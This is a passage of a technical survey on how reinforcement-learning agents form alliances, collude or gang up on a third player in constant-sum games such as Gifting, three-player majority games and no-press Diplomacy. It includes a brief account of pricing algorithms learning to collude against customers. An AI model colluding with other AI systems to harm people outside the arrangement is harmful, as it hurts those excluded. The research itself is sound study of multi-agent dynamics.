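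Hughes and colleagues trained three separate neural networks with a policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when it leads to a better payoff than expected. The networks had a memory of the current game and were seated at random in each one. Across ten training runs with different random seeds, gifts soon fell to zero and the games ended in three-way draws.

A second experiment replaced one learner with a program that copied whatever the first learner did, so every gift was returned. The first learner began giving chips, and the pair tied for the win. The remaining learner discarded its chips at first, but once this stopped earning it anything, its actions began to vary at random. Although it had lost, it could still break the tie between the other two by giving one of them a single chip.

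The second experiment narrows down what went wrong in the first. The learner could discover that exchanging gifts raises its payoff, and its network could represent the necessary behaviour, but it lacked a partner that reliably returned gifts. While gifts are rare and mostly go unreturned, a partner that is also learning from its own payoff has no incentive to return them reliably.

A single game and a single family of learning methods are too little evidence for Hughes and colleagues' conclusion that multi-agent reinforcement learning cannot create such reciprocity from nothing. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) discusses pricing programs that can learn to keep prices above the competitive level and to retaliate against a rival that undercuts them. These programs use Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation. *Self-Play Q-learners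 Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives a proof that Q-learning can also learn to cooperate in self-play. Neither setting is constant-sum, and the high prices hurt customers, who aren't players and can't offer one of the sellers a better deal. Still, these learners acquire the retaliation that was missing in Gifting, and they do so without a program that copies them.

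### Contracts

Hughes and colleagues added binding contracts so that players would not need to trust each other. At each step, a player can offer to take a particular action if a named partner takes a particular action in return. If two players make matching offers, the game allows them only the agreed actions. Each network uses the same payoffs to learn which contracts to offer and which moves to make.

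When two of the three learners could sign contracts, they consistently reached a two-way draw and shut out the third. When all three could sign, the number of contracts rose and discarding fell, but payoffs fluctuated through training as the learners competed for partners. In 50 games played after training, players who signed more contracts tended to finish with more chips. Hughes and colleagues count how many contracts each player signed, so their count doesn't show whether the same two players kept choosing each other.

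In a further version, players could break a contract, but a player that did not carry out the promised action within six steps lost 1, as much as the whole prize. No other player receives this penalty, so the payoffs no longer have a constant sum when a contract is broken. Learning was difficult at first because networks that act almost at random break most of their contracts and so learn never to sign any. To overcome this, the training program regularly selected a random contract for two players and made each of them offer it with a probability of at least one half.

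The learners first signed contracts in which both sides promised to discard. Later they learned that contracts to exchange gifts earned them more reward, and they formed alliances that gave two players 1/2 each and the third nothing. They gave fewer gifts than under binding contracts, probably because players still broke some promises.

In *Winning at Any Cost* (2021), Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues tried two other ways to help two learners form an alliance. Three separate learners played rock-paper-scissors. A lone winner takes 1 from each of the others, two winners take 1/2 each from the loser, and nobody wins if all three choose alike or all choose differently. Without this help, the learners ended up with average payoffs of zero. Schlechtinger and colleagues call this collusion among all three because regular patterns appeared in the learners' moves, but random play also averages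 zero, and three players cannot profit jointly from a zero-sum game.

They then made two learners partners. In one setting, the first partner sent its move to the second in advance. In the other, both received a reward for reducing the third player's payoff. The pair did well in both settings from about the 5th to the 40th of 100 training episodes. Average payoffs then mostly returned to zero, but the advantage lasted in a few runs with the joint reward.

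The partners' interests still conflict when one announces its move in advance. Suppose the first partner announces rock and the third player, the intended victim, moves at random. The second partner does best with paper. On average, it then gains 5/6, the first partner loses 2/3, and the third player loses only 1/6. A learner rewarded for its own results therefore has good reason to use the message against its sender. The joint reward removes this conflict, but the two partners then no longer learn only from their own payoffs.

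### Learning to bargain over a team

Binding agreements also made teams possible in *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020). Five independent learners each received a weight, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to earn a reward. A randomly chosen player proposed a team and a division of the reward. If every member accepted, the game ended and everyone outside the team got nothing. If any member refused, the game either continued with a new proposal or ended with no reward. The game is not constant-sum because it can end without a reward, but players who reach an agreement divide a fixed amount.

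Bachrach and colleagues compared the results with the Shapley value, a measure of bargaining power. If players join a team one by one in a random order, a player's Shapley value is the probability that its arrival turns a losing team into a winning one. For example, if three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats, and any two of them can form a majority, all three have the same Shapley value.

The learners' average payoffs were close to their Shapley values, but when some players were much stronger than others, the learners divided the reward more evenly than those values predict. They also bargained better than simple hand-written programs. In a group of five learners, a learner earned about 0.20 of the reward. A program that took its place earned 0.178 if it judged offers by the players' weights and 0.185 if it used their Shapley values.

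In another version, the players had to walk to a meeting place before they could form a team. The player with the greatest weight earned less the further away it started, because the others had time to agree without it. So a player can be left out for reasons unrelated to its strength or past behaviour.

These results show how much each player earns, not who teams up with whom. The averages for the bargaining game cover 200 separately trained groups, so if each group had settled on its own favourite team, the differences could have cancelled out. *Fair collaborative vehicle routing* (2023) likewise measures how players divide their gains. Its three learners bargained over sharing delivery routes and learned to split the savings equally, as bargaining theory predicts for that game.

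### Who helps and who attacks in free-for-all games

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, tracked both partnerships and victims. Players rewarded only for their own payoffs failed in much the same way as in Gifting. However, all the players ran one policy, so this did not test separate learners, and the games were not constant-sum.

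In the first game, Prisoner's Buddy, each of five players chooses another player or sits out. Two players who choose each other earn 2 each. If only one chooses the other, the chooser loses 2 and the chosen player gains 1. Selfish players formed no teams and earned nothing. In the second game, Oasis, three simulated bodies compete for food that can keep only two of them alive, and they can attack each other. Selfish players died roughly equally often, which suggests that no two had teamed up against the third.

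Baker then trained the players with shared rewards. The program drew new groups and degrees of sharing for every game and gave each player only unreliable information about who shared with whom, so players had to judge from behaviour who was on their side. When Baker tested them with purely selfish rewards, they formed lasting pairs in Prisoner's Buddy, and in Oasis a single player suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game. Players trained in fixed teams of two against one did even better, so the game allowed a stronger alliance than the learners found.

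There is less evidence about alliances from other free-for-all games, even those that depend on them. John Nash and three colleagues designed So Long Sucker, a four-player game, so that players need allies and eventually have to betray them. Sharan and Adak (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, trained one network to play all four seats in a version without negotiation. It earned about half the maximum reward, while random play scored slightly below zero. But this reward mostly reflected legal moves and short games, and Sharan and Adak report no figures on who helped or betrayed whom.

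A LessWrong post from January 2026, *So Long Sucker*, had four language models play the game of that name against each other 162 times, without any training on it. GPT-OSS 120B won 67% of the short games but only 10% of the long ones, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 9% to 90%. The length of the game strongly affected which model won, but win rates are not enough to tell whether the winner had help.

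The other evidence is descriptive. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that learned to block opponents and to give way when overtaking was unsafe, in races with up to four competitors. In *Implementing and solving a multiplayer snake game environment using self-play*, Francis describes four simulated snakes, two of which learned to curl around a piece of fruit so that others would crash into them. Blocking and trapping harm other players, but they count as targeting only if several players direct the harm at the same player.

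*PyTAG* (Balla, Long and colleagues, 2024) trained policies by self-play on several tabletop games and evaluated them against simple programs and a tree-search player. Its collection of games includes Love Letter, a card game for two to four players in which some cards require the player to choose a target. A record of those choices would show directly whether players gang up, which scores against a fixed set of opponents do not show.

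## What changes when one set of parameters plays every seat?

A policy that fills every seat always averages the equal share, so training cannot raise this average. Self-play programs instead treat the other copies as fixed. In the loop that Ge and colleagues describe, the program calculates which actions would have earned one player more, given the others' actions. The other copies use the same strategy, so they change too, but the calculation ignores this.

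Each update depends on how much a copy gains, not on how the others share the loss. A losing copy also adds its loss to the training data, but the resulting update can only improve that copy's own choices, and a player whom two others have shut out may have no better choice to learn.

### Slopes in the three-person majority game

The three-person majority game, in which two players who name each other take 1/2 each from the third, is small enough to work out in full. Put the players in a circle, so that 2 comes after 1, 3 after 2, and 1 after 3. Let p₁ be the probability that player 1 names the next player in the circle, and define p₂ and p₃ in the same way. Players 1 and 2 then name each other with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and player 1's average payoff is:

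U₁ = ½[p₁(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₁)] − p₂(1 − p₃)

The terms in the square brackets are player 1's chances of pairing with player 2 and with player 3. The last term is the chance that those two pair with each other. With p₂ and p₃ fixed, the slope of U₁ with respect to p₁ is ½(1 − p₂ − p₃). Writing x₁ = p₁ − ½ for player 1's lean away from an even mix, and likewise for the others, gives:

- Player 1's slope: −(x₂ + x₃)/2
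- Player 2's slope: −(x₁ + x₃)/2
- Player 3's slope: −(x₁ + x₂)/2

If players 2 and 3 both lean towards the next player in the circle, player 2 favours player 3 and player 3 favours player 1. Player 1 then does better by naming player 3, the player before it, so player 1's slope is negative.

Suppose each probability changes at a speed equal to its slope. At the even mix all three slopes are zero, so nothing moves. If all three players have the same lean x, each slope is −x, so the lean shrinks at a rate of 1. If instead the three leans add up to zero, x₂ + x₃ = −x₁ and player 1's slope is +x₁/2. The same holds for the other players, so differences between the seats grow at a rate of ½. Any small disturbance is a combination of a common lean, which shrinks, and differences between seats, which grow.

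### A policy that doesn't know its seat

A shared policy that receives no seat number has a single probability p for all three players, so the seats cannot differ. Training moves the policy to the even mix from any starting point. A pair then forms in three games out of four, but which copy is left out is random, and every seat's average payoff is zero.

Every seat would also average zero at any other value of p, because the players' situations are identical. Training changes p even though doing so cannot change the policy's payoff. When all three copies lean by x, a small further lean by player 1 alone changes its payoff at a rate of −x, while the same change by the other two contributes +x. The two effects cancel, but self-play counts only the first. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding result for two players in *Best Response Shaping*, showing that in a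 symmetric zero-sum game, a program that accounts for both copies' changes finds a slope of exactly zero.

The even mix also gives a policy without seat numbers its best chance of forming a pair. The probability that some pair forms is ¾ − 3x², which is highest at x = 0. As with independent learners, each player's slope is half the slope of that probability, so the copies learn as though forming a pair were a shared goal.

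*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies players who share a goal. In its example, two identical taxis each choose between passengers going home and passengers going to work. They earn 2 if they take different groups and 1 if they make the same trip. If both taxis must follow the same rule, the best rule is to choose by coin toss. Neither taxi can then do better by changing alone, but if one becomes more likely to choose home, the other does better by choosing work.

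Emmons and colleagues proved that a shared strategy is always an equilibrium if no small shared change can improve it. They also proved that, except in games with certain ties, such a strategy can be improved by small changes that differ between players if it is randomized. The majority game has such ties, but the growth rate of ½ shows directly that it is unstable. In the games that Emmons and colleagues generated at random, with two to five players, the best shared strategy they found was randomized, and therefore unstable, in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the size of the game.

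### A policy that knows its seat

Developers often want copies to take on different roles. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that players with one shared network cannot learn different policies unless the network receives a signal that identifies the player. They prove that players can reach optimal policies when this signal is added. In the majority game, the signal also lets two players exclude the third.

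Suppose that early in training the policy names seat 2 from seat 1 in 52% of games, names seat 1 from seat 2 equally often, and mixes evenly in seat 3. If each seat has its own entry in a table of probabilities, training continues as follows:

| Seats 1 and 2 each name the other | They form a pair | Average payoff to seats 1 and 2 | Average payoff to seat 3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 27% | 0.015 each | −0.03 | 0 |
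| 60% | 36% | 0.08 each | −0.16 | 3.2 |
| 75% | 56% | 0.22 each | −0.44 | 5.1 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.50 each | −1.00 | 6.4 |

In every row, the average over the seats is zero, and so is seat 3's slope. Seats 1 and 2 favour each other equally, so seat 3 gains nothing by choosing one over the other, and its growing losses produce no correction.

A table with a separate entry for each seat amounts to three independent learners stored in one place. Some neural networks come close to this. *HyperMARL* (2024) describes networks that generate each player's weights from that player's number, and notes that the simplest version, without a shared bias term, is equivalent to training separate policies. But in most networks, an update from one seat's experience also changes how the policy plays the other seats.

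Suppose an update that changes one seat's probability by 1 unit spills over to the other seats, changing each of their probabilities by s units in the same direction. The common lean then shrinks at rate 1 + 2s, and differences between seats grow at rate (1 − s)/2.

| Spillover s | Common lean | Differences between seats | Time for a difference to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate entries) | −1.0 | +0.50 | 4.6 |
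| 0.5 | −2.0 | +0.25 | 9.2 |
| 0.9 | −2.8 | +0.05 | 46 |
| 1 (no seat number) | −3.0 | 0 | never |

Sharing parameters slows the drift towards a fixed pair, but only complete sharing stops it. The slowdown may matter in practice because training might end before a pair has formed. Consistent with this slowdown, Li, Lou and colleagues (2023) observe in *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that ordinary parameter sharing makes it hard for players with different identities to develop sufficiently different strategies.

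Assigning players to seats at random does not prevent the pairing. Ge and colleagues note that random roles make any game symmetric, in the sense that every player has the same prospects before the draw. But if the policy has learned that seats 1 and 2 name each other, the convention depends on the seat numbers, so swapping identical copies between seats changes nothing, and whichever copy is assigned seat 3 loses 1. To remove the convention, a developer would have to hide the seat numbers or scramble them separately for each player.

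Even without numbers to identify them, copies can tell one another apart by what happened earlier in a game. As Emmons and colleagues note, players with the same strategy need not behave identically, because the strategy responds to each player's situation. Suppose three copies play ten rounds with the rule "name the player you paired with last time, or choose at random if you had no partner". A pair forms in the first round with probability ¾ and then lasts to the end. On average, one copy loses 9.7 of the ten rounds, and no copy can gain by breaking the rule. Because which copy loses out is random in each game, average payoffs by seat would not reveal the alliance.

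### Can the pair change partners?

Once seats 1 and 2 always name each other, seat 3 loses 1 whichever of them it names, so its choice can drift. If seat 3 comes to name seat 1 every time, seat 1 can earn 1/2 with either partner and may drift from naming seat 2 to naming seat 3. Six such changes, none of which lowers the payoff of the player making it, lead through all three pairs and back to the start.

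Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020) proved in *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* that, under a widely used family of learning rules called follow the regularized leader, an equilibrium can be stable and attract nearby strategies only if each player has a single best reply. *Survival of the strictest* (2021) extends the result to learners with only partial information about their payoffs. No equilibrium of the majority game meets this condition, because the excluded player always has two equally good replies. Learning can still settle which two players pair up without settling the third player's choice.

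Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2024), in *Nash Equilibrium and Learning Dynamics in Three-Player Matching m-Action Games*, studied three separate learners in games where each player has an advantage over one opponent and a disadvantage against the other. With two actions, one class of these games has the same slopes as the majority game plus an extra term that pushes the players to rotate. From almost any starting point, the learners move away from the even mix and then cycle through the same six states in a fixed order, whereas learners in two-player matching pennies circle the equilibrium without moving further away. The majority game lacks the extra term, so only chance could move the players from one pair to the next. A policy that has almost stopped trying other actions could therefore keep the same pair for a very long time.

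### Which convention does training pick?

The majority vote game, where three players choose 0 or 1 and a lone dissenter loses, has the opposite dynamics. If y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the players' leans towards choosing 1, player 1's slope is y₂ + y₃. A common lean grows at a rate of 2, while differences between seats shrink at a rate of 1. A shared policy therefore moves away from the 50/50 mix even without a seat number, and all the copies settle on the same choice, so none of them is the lone dissenter.

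Ge and colleagues ran self-play 100 times from a strategy that chose one number 49% of the time and the other 51%. Self-play settled on the first number in 48 runs and the second in 52. Since every run began from the same strategy, chance events in the sampled games must have determined which number it settled on.

The starting lean had so little effect because the noise was much larger. In a single sampled game, choosing the second number is better by 1 if both opponents chose it, worse by 1 if neither did, and equally good if they split. If each opponent chooses it 51% of the time, the average advantage is 0.02, but its standard deviation from game to game is about 0.71, roughly 35 times as large. Ge and colleagues also added a penalty for moving away from the 49–51 mix. Even with the strongest penalty, 42 runs settled on the number that was less likely at the start.

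Chance has a similar effect in games where the players share a goal. In one test in *PopGen* (2026), two copies have to meet at one of four landmarks. Each trained policy committed to a single landmark. Groups of four policies, trained with different random seeds, covered 2.8 of the four landmarks on average, close to the 2.7 expected if each policy had picked at random. In one group, all four settled on the western landmark. A random seed affects both the initial weights and the sampled games, so this result doesn't separate their effects.

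*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) also found incompatible conventions in a traffic game, a navigation game with communication, and a game about taking risks together. But in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers trained with five seeds did about as well with each other as with their own copies. A shared convention may come from the roads, the rewards or the training method rather than the seed.

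### When the choice never starts to matter

The players in these experiments were nearly indifferent only at first, because once most copies favour one number or landmark, the others have a good reason to follow. But in the three-way duel with equal shots, a player's choice of target never affects its own chances as long as nobody retaliates. The experiments above don't measure how a shared policy settles such a choice, so the following explanations are inferences from how training works.

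As in Kuhn poker, the initial weights and sampling noise can create a preference that the payoff doesn't correct. With policy-gradient methods, sampling noise changes the policy less as one action becomes rare, so a strong preference tends to last.

The training method may also favour actions that are already likely. Many programs use clipping, which limits how much an action's probability can change in one update relative to its current value. With a limit of 20%, a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, but a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Researchers had reported that training with random rewards produced large gains in mathematics for one family of language models, though not for several others, and attributed the gains to clipping that favoured already likely outputs. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) treats that explanation as unsettled. If the explanation is right, clipping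 could also strengthen a habit of attacking one opponent when all targets are equally good.

An entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting unpredictably, has the opposite effect. In the duel, no difference in payoff counteracts the bonus, so even a tiny one would eventually make a shooter choose targets at random. The bonus has much less effect on choices that change the payoff. In the majority game, a bonus of weight τ (multiplied by the entropy in natural units) reduces the growth rate of differences between seats from ½ to ½ − 4τ. Above τ = ⅛, training returns to the even mix from any starting point. At τ = 0.01, the growth rate is still 0.46, and a pair forms almost as firmly as before. The small bonus mainly affects the excluded seat, which keeps choosing evenly between the partners. Both partners then have a clear reason to stay together, so a small entropy bonus can make an alliance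 more stable.

Sharing parameters also affects learning directly, because what the policy learns in one situation carries over to others. In the majority game with leans of 0.2 for seat 1, −0.2 for seat 2 and 0.1 for seat 3, the slopes are 0.05, −0.15 and 0. Seat 3's own payoff gives it no reason to change, so with separate parameters its probability would stay where it was. But with a spillover of one half, the updates from the other two seats move that probability by ½ × (0.05 − 0.15) = −0.05 per unit of time, back towards an even mix.

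In larger games, a policy could learn a targeting habit in one situation and carry it into another. If it has learned to shoot the more accurate opponent when this improves its own chances, it may keep shooting whoever resembles that opponent even when accuracy is equal. All the copies would then share the habit, whereas separate learners could each acquire a different one. This makes targeting more likely under shared parameters. In the duel, if every copy shoots the lowest-numbered opponent, seat 3 gets most of the wins.

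### Crediting copies with one another's payoffs

It might seem that copies would stop excluding one another if each received credit for the others' payoffs as well as its own. In a constant-sum game this does surprisingly little. Let C be the total payoff, and suppose each copy's reward is its own payoff U plus a fraction w of everybody else's. The others' payoffs add up to C − U, so the reward is:

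U + w(C − U) = (1 − w)U + wC

The last term is a constant, so sharing only multiplies every slope by 1 − w. At w = ½, the policy learns the same things half as fast, but noise and an entropy bonus have relatively more influence. In the majority game, an entropy bonus of 1/16 would then be enough to keep the even mix stable. At w = 1, every slope is zero, so the policy cannot learn anything from its rewards, including how to play well.

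A designer who shares rewards among only some of the seats has chosen the alliance, which can now form in training without a chance difference to start it. If seats 1 and 2 each receive the sum of their two payoffs, seat 1's slope towards naming seat 2 is ¾ at the even mix, compared with zero when seat 1 receives only its own payoff.

When the total payoff isn't fixed, crediting copies with each other's payoffs can teach them to cooperate. Aghajohari and colleagues proved that, in symmetric two-player games, accounting for both copies' changes is equivalent to having them share their rewards. They added this form of self-play to a method that trains a policy against an opponent making its best reply. In the Coin Game, where two players collect coins and can take each other's, these policies earned 0.33 against their own copies, close to the 0.34 earned by full cooperation. Policies trained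 without this self-play did not cooperate with their own copies.

### Learning to cooperate from a shared table

*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that copies can learn to cooperate even without sharing rewards. In each round, a player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The two players share one table, which estimates the value of each action after each possible outcome of the previous round. At the start, the table favours defecting after every outcome, and its estimates for cooperation are optimistic.

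Both players defect at first, and the poor payoff lowers the estimate for defecting again. Once it drops below the estimate for cooperating, both switch at the same moment because they read the same table. For a while they alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Then the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation also falls, and the players reach a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects if they differed.

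Two copies that share a table switch to cooperation together, so neither has to start by cooperating alone. Independent learners in Gifting faced that risk when they gave away a chip. The proof depends on the shared table and on the starting values, although simulations with separate tables have also produced cooperation most of the time. In experiments with 100 runs per setting, cooperation was more likely when the program changed its estimates in small steps and rarely tried the action that seemed worse. Cooperation never appeared when the program tried that action a fifth of the time. Sharing parameters is not enough by itself, since the selfish players in Baker's Prisoner's Buddy all ran one policy and still formed no teams.

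In a constant-sum game, copies that all change strategy together cannot raise their average payoff. Two of them can still gain by changing strategy together against a third, but only if the policy treats the three differently, which requires a seat number, a memory of earlier moves or some other way to tell them apart.

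## What did self-play produce in Diplomacy?

In Diplomacy, a shared policy has the information to tell its copies apart, because each copy plays a named power with its own place on the map and every player sees all past orders. Self-play has produced policies that do well among their own copies, while a lone outsider playing against those copies usually does very badly. The reason is less clear, because most experiments report scores but not who attacked or supported whom.

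### Orders, support and scoring

Seven powers (Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey) compete on a map with 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres and the same number of armies and fleets. It captures a centre by occupying it, and extra centres let it build more units. A power that controls 18 centres wins outright. If nobody does, the survivors can agree to a draw. Some starting positions are better than others, so uneven results between copies are not enough to show an alliance. In the human games that Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) collected for *No Press Diplomacy*, Turkey won 7.2% of the time and Italy 3.6%.

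All players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another power's. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support to succeed.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which France and Germany each send an army to Burgundy, one from Paris and the other from Munich. The armies block each other unless France also orders its army in Marseille to support the one from Paris, in which case France takes Burgundy with two units against one. Italy can cut that support by attacking Marseille from Piedmont. The attack captures nothing, but it restores the block, so Italy can decide whether France advances.

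Most self-play research on Diplomacy uses the no-press form, in which players cannot send messages. They can still signal through their orders, for example by supporting a neighbour's unit to propose an alliance. However, support for a move only works if it matches the move the other player orders.

For games that end in a draw, many of these experiments use sum-of-squares scoring. If power i holds Cᵢ centres, it scores:

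Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

The seven players' scores add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum and an equal share is 14.3%. An outright winner scores 1.

Under this rule, a small power can act as kingmaker with little loss to its own score. Suppose three powers remain, with 15, 15 and 4 centres. They score 48.3%, 48.3% and 3.4%. If the smallest power helps one rival take two centres from the other, the large powers score 61.0% and 35.7%. The small power loses less than a tenth of a percentage point, while its choice moves almost 13 points from one rival to the other. However, it scores nothing if it helps the leader reach 18 centres.

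### Support between copies of DipNet

Paquette and colleagues trained a neural network, DipNet, to imitate human games and then continued its training with self-play. One network played all seven powers and learned from all their experience. Its inputs included the power it was playing and the previous orders, encoded to show which powers each order helped or threatened. The first of these inputs is a seat label, which allows a policy to learn a fixed pairing, as the previous section explained.

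Half of DipNet's reward came from the result of the game. A winner received 34 points, and in a draw the powers divided them in proportion to their centres. Under this rule, a power loses none of these points by choosing one rival over another, as long as it keeps its own centres and nobody wins.

The other half of the reward gave a power +1 for each centre it gained and −1 for each it lost. This half was not constant-sum, because 12 centres start neutral and a power can capture them without taking a point from anyone. Before any discounting of later rewards, the seven copies together could earn between 17 and 23 points per game. They shared an interest in capturing the neutral centres, but once every centre had an owner, a copy could gain one only by taking it from another copy.

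To measure cooperation, Paquette and colleagues counted support orders in two ways:

- The cross-support ratio is the share of all support orders that help another power's unit.
- The effective cross-support ratio is the share of those orders without which the supported attack or defence would have failed.

They ran 1,000 games for each version of the network, with that version playing all the powers. The last column below is the product of the two ratios.

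| Players | Cross-support | Effective share of it | Effective cross-support per 1,000 support orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11.3 |
| Humans, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34.0 |
| DipNet after imitation | 7.4% | 10.2% | 7.5 |
| DipNet after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 4.8 |
| DipNet variant that cannot see the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | 0.8 |

Self-play made the copies support one another more often, but effective support fell by about a third. Paquette and colleagues concluded that cooperation deteriorated, in line with earlier findings that simple policy-gradient learners fail to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. The last row partly supports this conclusion, because it shows that a network that cannot see the board often supports other powers but hardly ever helps them. A high cross-support ratio is therefore not evidence of an alliance.

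The effective ratio also excludes support that deters attacks by making a unit look well defended. Both ratios pool the seven powers, so they cannot show whether DipNet's copies formed fixed pairs. They would be the same whether England always supported France or every power supported all its neighbours equally.

Self-play nevertheless made a table of copies harder for an outsider to score against. In tests by Anthony and colleagues, a lone imitation-trained DipNet scored 8.3% against six self-play copies, while a lone self-play DipNet scored 15.1% against six imitation-trained copies. So six copies can hold an outsider well below the equal share even if they rarely give each other effective support.

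### DORA, trained from scratch

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) combined imitation of human play with a search one turn ahead. Its program, SearchBot, searches for an equilibrium among likely orders for all seven powers, assuming that everyone will play like the imitation model from the next turn on. It scored 26.6% in anonymous online games against humans.

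In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) replaced the human games with self-play. Their program, DORA, starts from random networks. On each turn of a training game, one network proposes orders for every power and another estimates the final scores. DORA then searches for an approximate equilibrium among the proposed orders, and the networks learn to predict the results of the search. It also tries small changes to promising orders to find moves that the proposing network would miss.

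A simplified version of this method provably converges to an equilibrium with two players. In a variant that pits France against Austria on the full map, DORA averaged 87% over 26 games against top human players. The convergence guarantee does not extend to seven players, where the results were very different.

Bakhtin and colleagues seated one player of one kind with six copies of another. A lone SearchBot scored 1.1% among six copies of DORA, and a lone DORA scored 11.0% among six SearchBots. Both scores are below the equal share of one seventh, or about 14.3%. The lone player also did badly when all seven players were DORA but it came from a training run with a different random seed. It scored 7.5% when it came from the first run and 3.2% when it came from the second.

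Another agent started training from human play. Throughout training, a fixed imitation network proposed its orders, which limited how far its games could stray from human ones. This agent scored 36.3% against six SearchBots but only 3.2% against six copies of DORA. A lone DORA scored 2.2% against six copies of the human-started agent.

### Strength, conventions or combining?

These scores have three plausible explanations. DORA may be stronger than its opponents, its copies may follow conventions that outsiders don't know, or the copies may work together against the outsider.

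A simple model shows what strength alone would predict. Suppose a player's average score is its strength divided by the total strength at the table. A player with s times the strength of each of its six opponents then scores s/(s + 6). If the roles are reversed, the lone player scores 1/(1 + 6s). The first score in each row below determines s, which gives a prediction for the reversed match:

| Lone player and its opponents | Lone player's score | Prediction with roles reversed | Actual score with roles reversed |
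|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot among humans | 30.9% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Human-started agent among SearchBots | 36.3% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| DORA among SearchBots | 11.0% | 18.4% | 1.1% |
| First DORA run among copies of the second | 7.5% | 25.5% | 3.2% |
| DORA among human-started agents | 2.2% | 55.3% | 3.2% |

The 30.9% in the first row is SearchBot's online result recalculated with sum-of-squares scoring. The 5.7% comes from 35 games in which Gray and colleagues had two leading human players take turns playing against six SearchBots. Differences in strength can account for both numbers, although the close match is partly luck, since the experts were better than the average online player.

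The model also predicts the correct direction in the second row, but not in the three rows with DORA. If one policy were stronger, it would score more than the equal share of 14.3% when it played alone among the other's copies. In each of these three rows, both lone players score less than that. DORA's score among SearchBots is only about two standard errors below the equal share, but the gap is much larger in the other two rows. A difference in strength may contribute to these results, but it cannot fully explain them.

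Bakhtin and colleagues favour the explanation that separate training runs settled on incompatible conventions. For example, two allied powers may be able to take a province equally well with either one attacking and the other supporting. Copies that have learned the same convention succeed, but an outsider that has learned the other one fails with them, even though its orders would have worked among its own copies. An agent can also mispredict the other powers when no alliance is involved. SearchBot assumes that they play roughly like humans, so at a table of DORAs it prepares for the wrong attacks.

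Equilibrium theory predicts the same pattern of low scores. If seven copies of a policy are in equilibrium, an outsider that takes over one seat cannot do better there than the copy it replaced, so its average score over the seven powers is at most 14.3%. If two policies are at different equilibria, this limit applies to a lone player of either kind against six copies of the other. The theory doesn't predict how far below the limit the outsider will score, or whether the copies will gang up on it. It's also uncertain how close these policies are to an equilibrium. Anthony and colleagues found programs that scored up to 48% against six copies of their self-play agents.

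The same agents provide good evidence for conventions. They all started from an imitation of human play, and agents from separate runs remained nearly compatible. For three variants of the training method, a lone agent from one run averaged 14.4%, 12.9% and 12.7% among copies from another, compared with 7.5% and 3.2% for the two DORA runs. The methods differ in other ways too, but a common starting point would explain why the runs ended with similar conventions.

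In a more controlled comparison, Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of their human-started agent, one with fixed human proposals and one whose proposals also changed during training. After 100,000 updates, the first scored 34.3% against six SearchBots and the second scored 20.5%. By 300,000 updates, the scores had fallen to 28.4% and 18.6%. Self-play thus seems to pull a policy away from human conventions even when it starts with them.

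The incompatibility is less likely to come from chance in the search. Gray and colleagues ran SearchBot's search several times on the same positions and averaged the strategies. The averages were about as close to equilibrium as the individual strategies, which would not happen if each search had found a different, incompatible equilibrium. DORA's conventions therefore probably come from what its networks have learned.

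### Could the copies be combining against the outsider?

DORA's training did not reward recognising outsiders, because copies of DORA held all the seats. The copies also cannot treat an outsider differently on the first turn, when the network's only input is the starting position. After that, they can respond to unusual moves. In self-play, each copy occasionally chose at random among its candidate orders, so the policy had a chance to learn how to exploit unusual play. If an outsider's moves leave it exposed to several neighbours, they may all attack it at once, which would count as targeting.

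The copies had little to gain on average from such an attack. When they held SearchBot to 1.1%, they averaged 16.5% each, about two points more than an equal share. This doesn't rule out the attack, since a particular neighbour may gain much more than the average.

Records of the orders could show whether an outsider does badly because the copies combine against it or because it doesn't share their conventions, which scores alone cannot show. The most direct test would compare how often copies attack a power in similar positions when an outsider plays it and when another copy does. If the copies combine, they should attack the outsider more often than they attack each other, and support one another's attacks on it more than attacks on other copies. If the outsider suffers only from failed coordination, the copies should attack it about as often as they attack each other, but more of its joint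 moves should fail.

Because DORA's network also sees recent orders, a researcher could run a cleaner test by keeping a position fixed and replacing the outsider's last orders with orders a copy might have given. If the copies then attack the outsider less, they are responding to how it played and not just to where its units stand.

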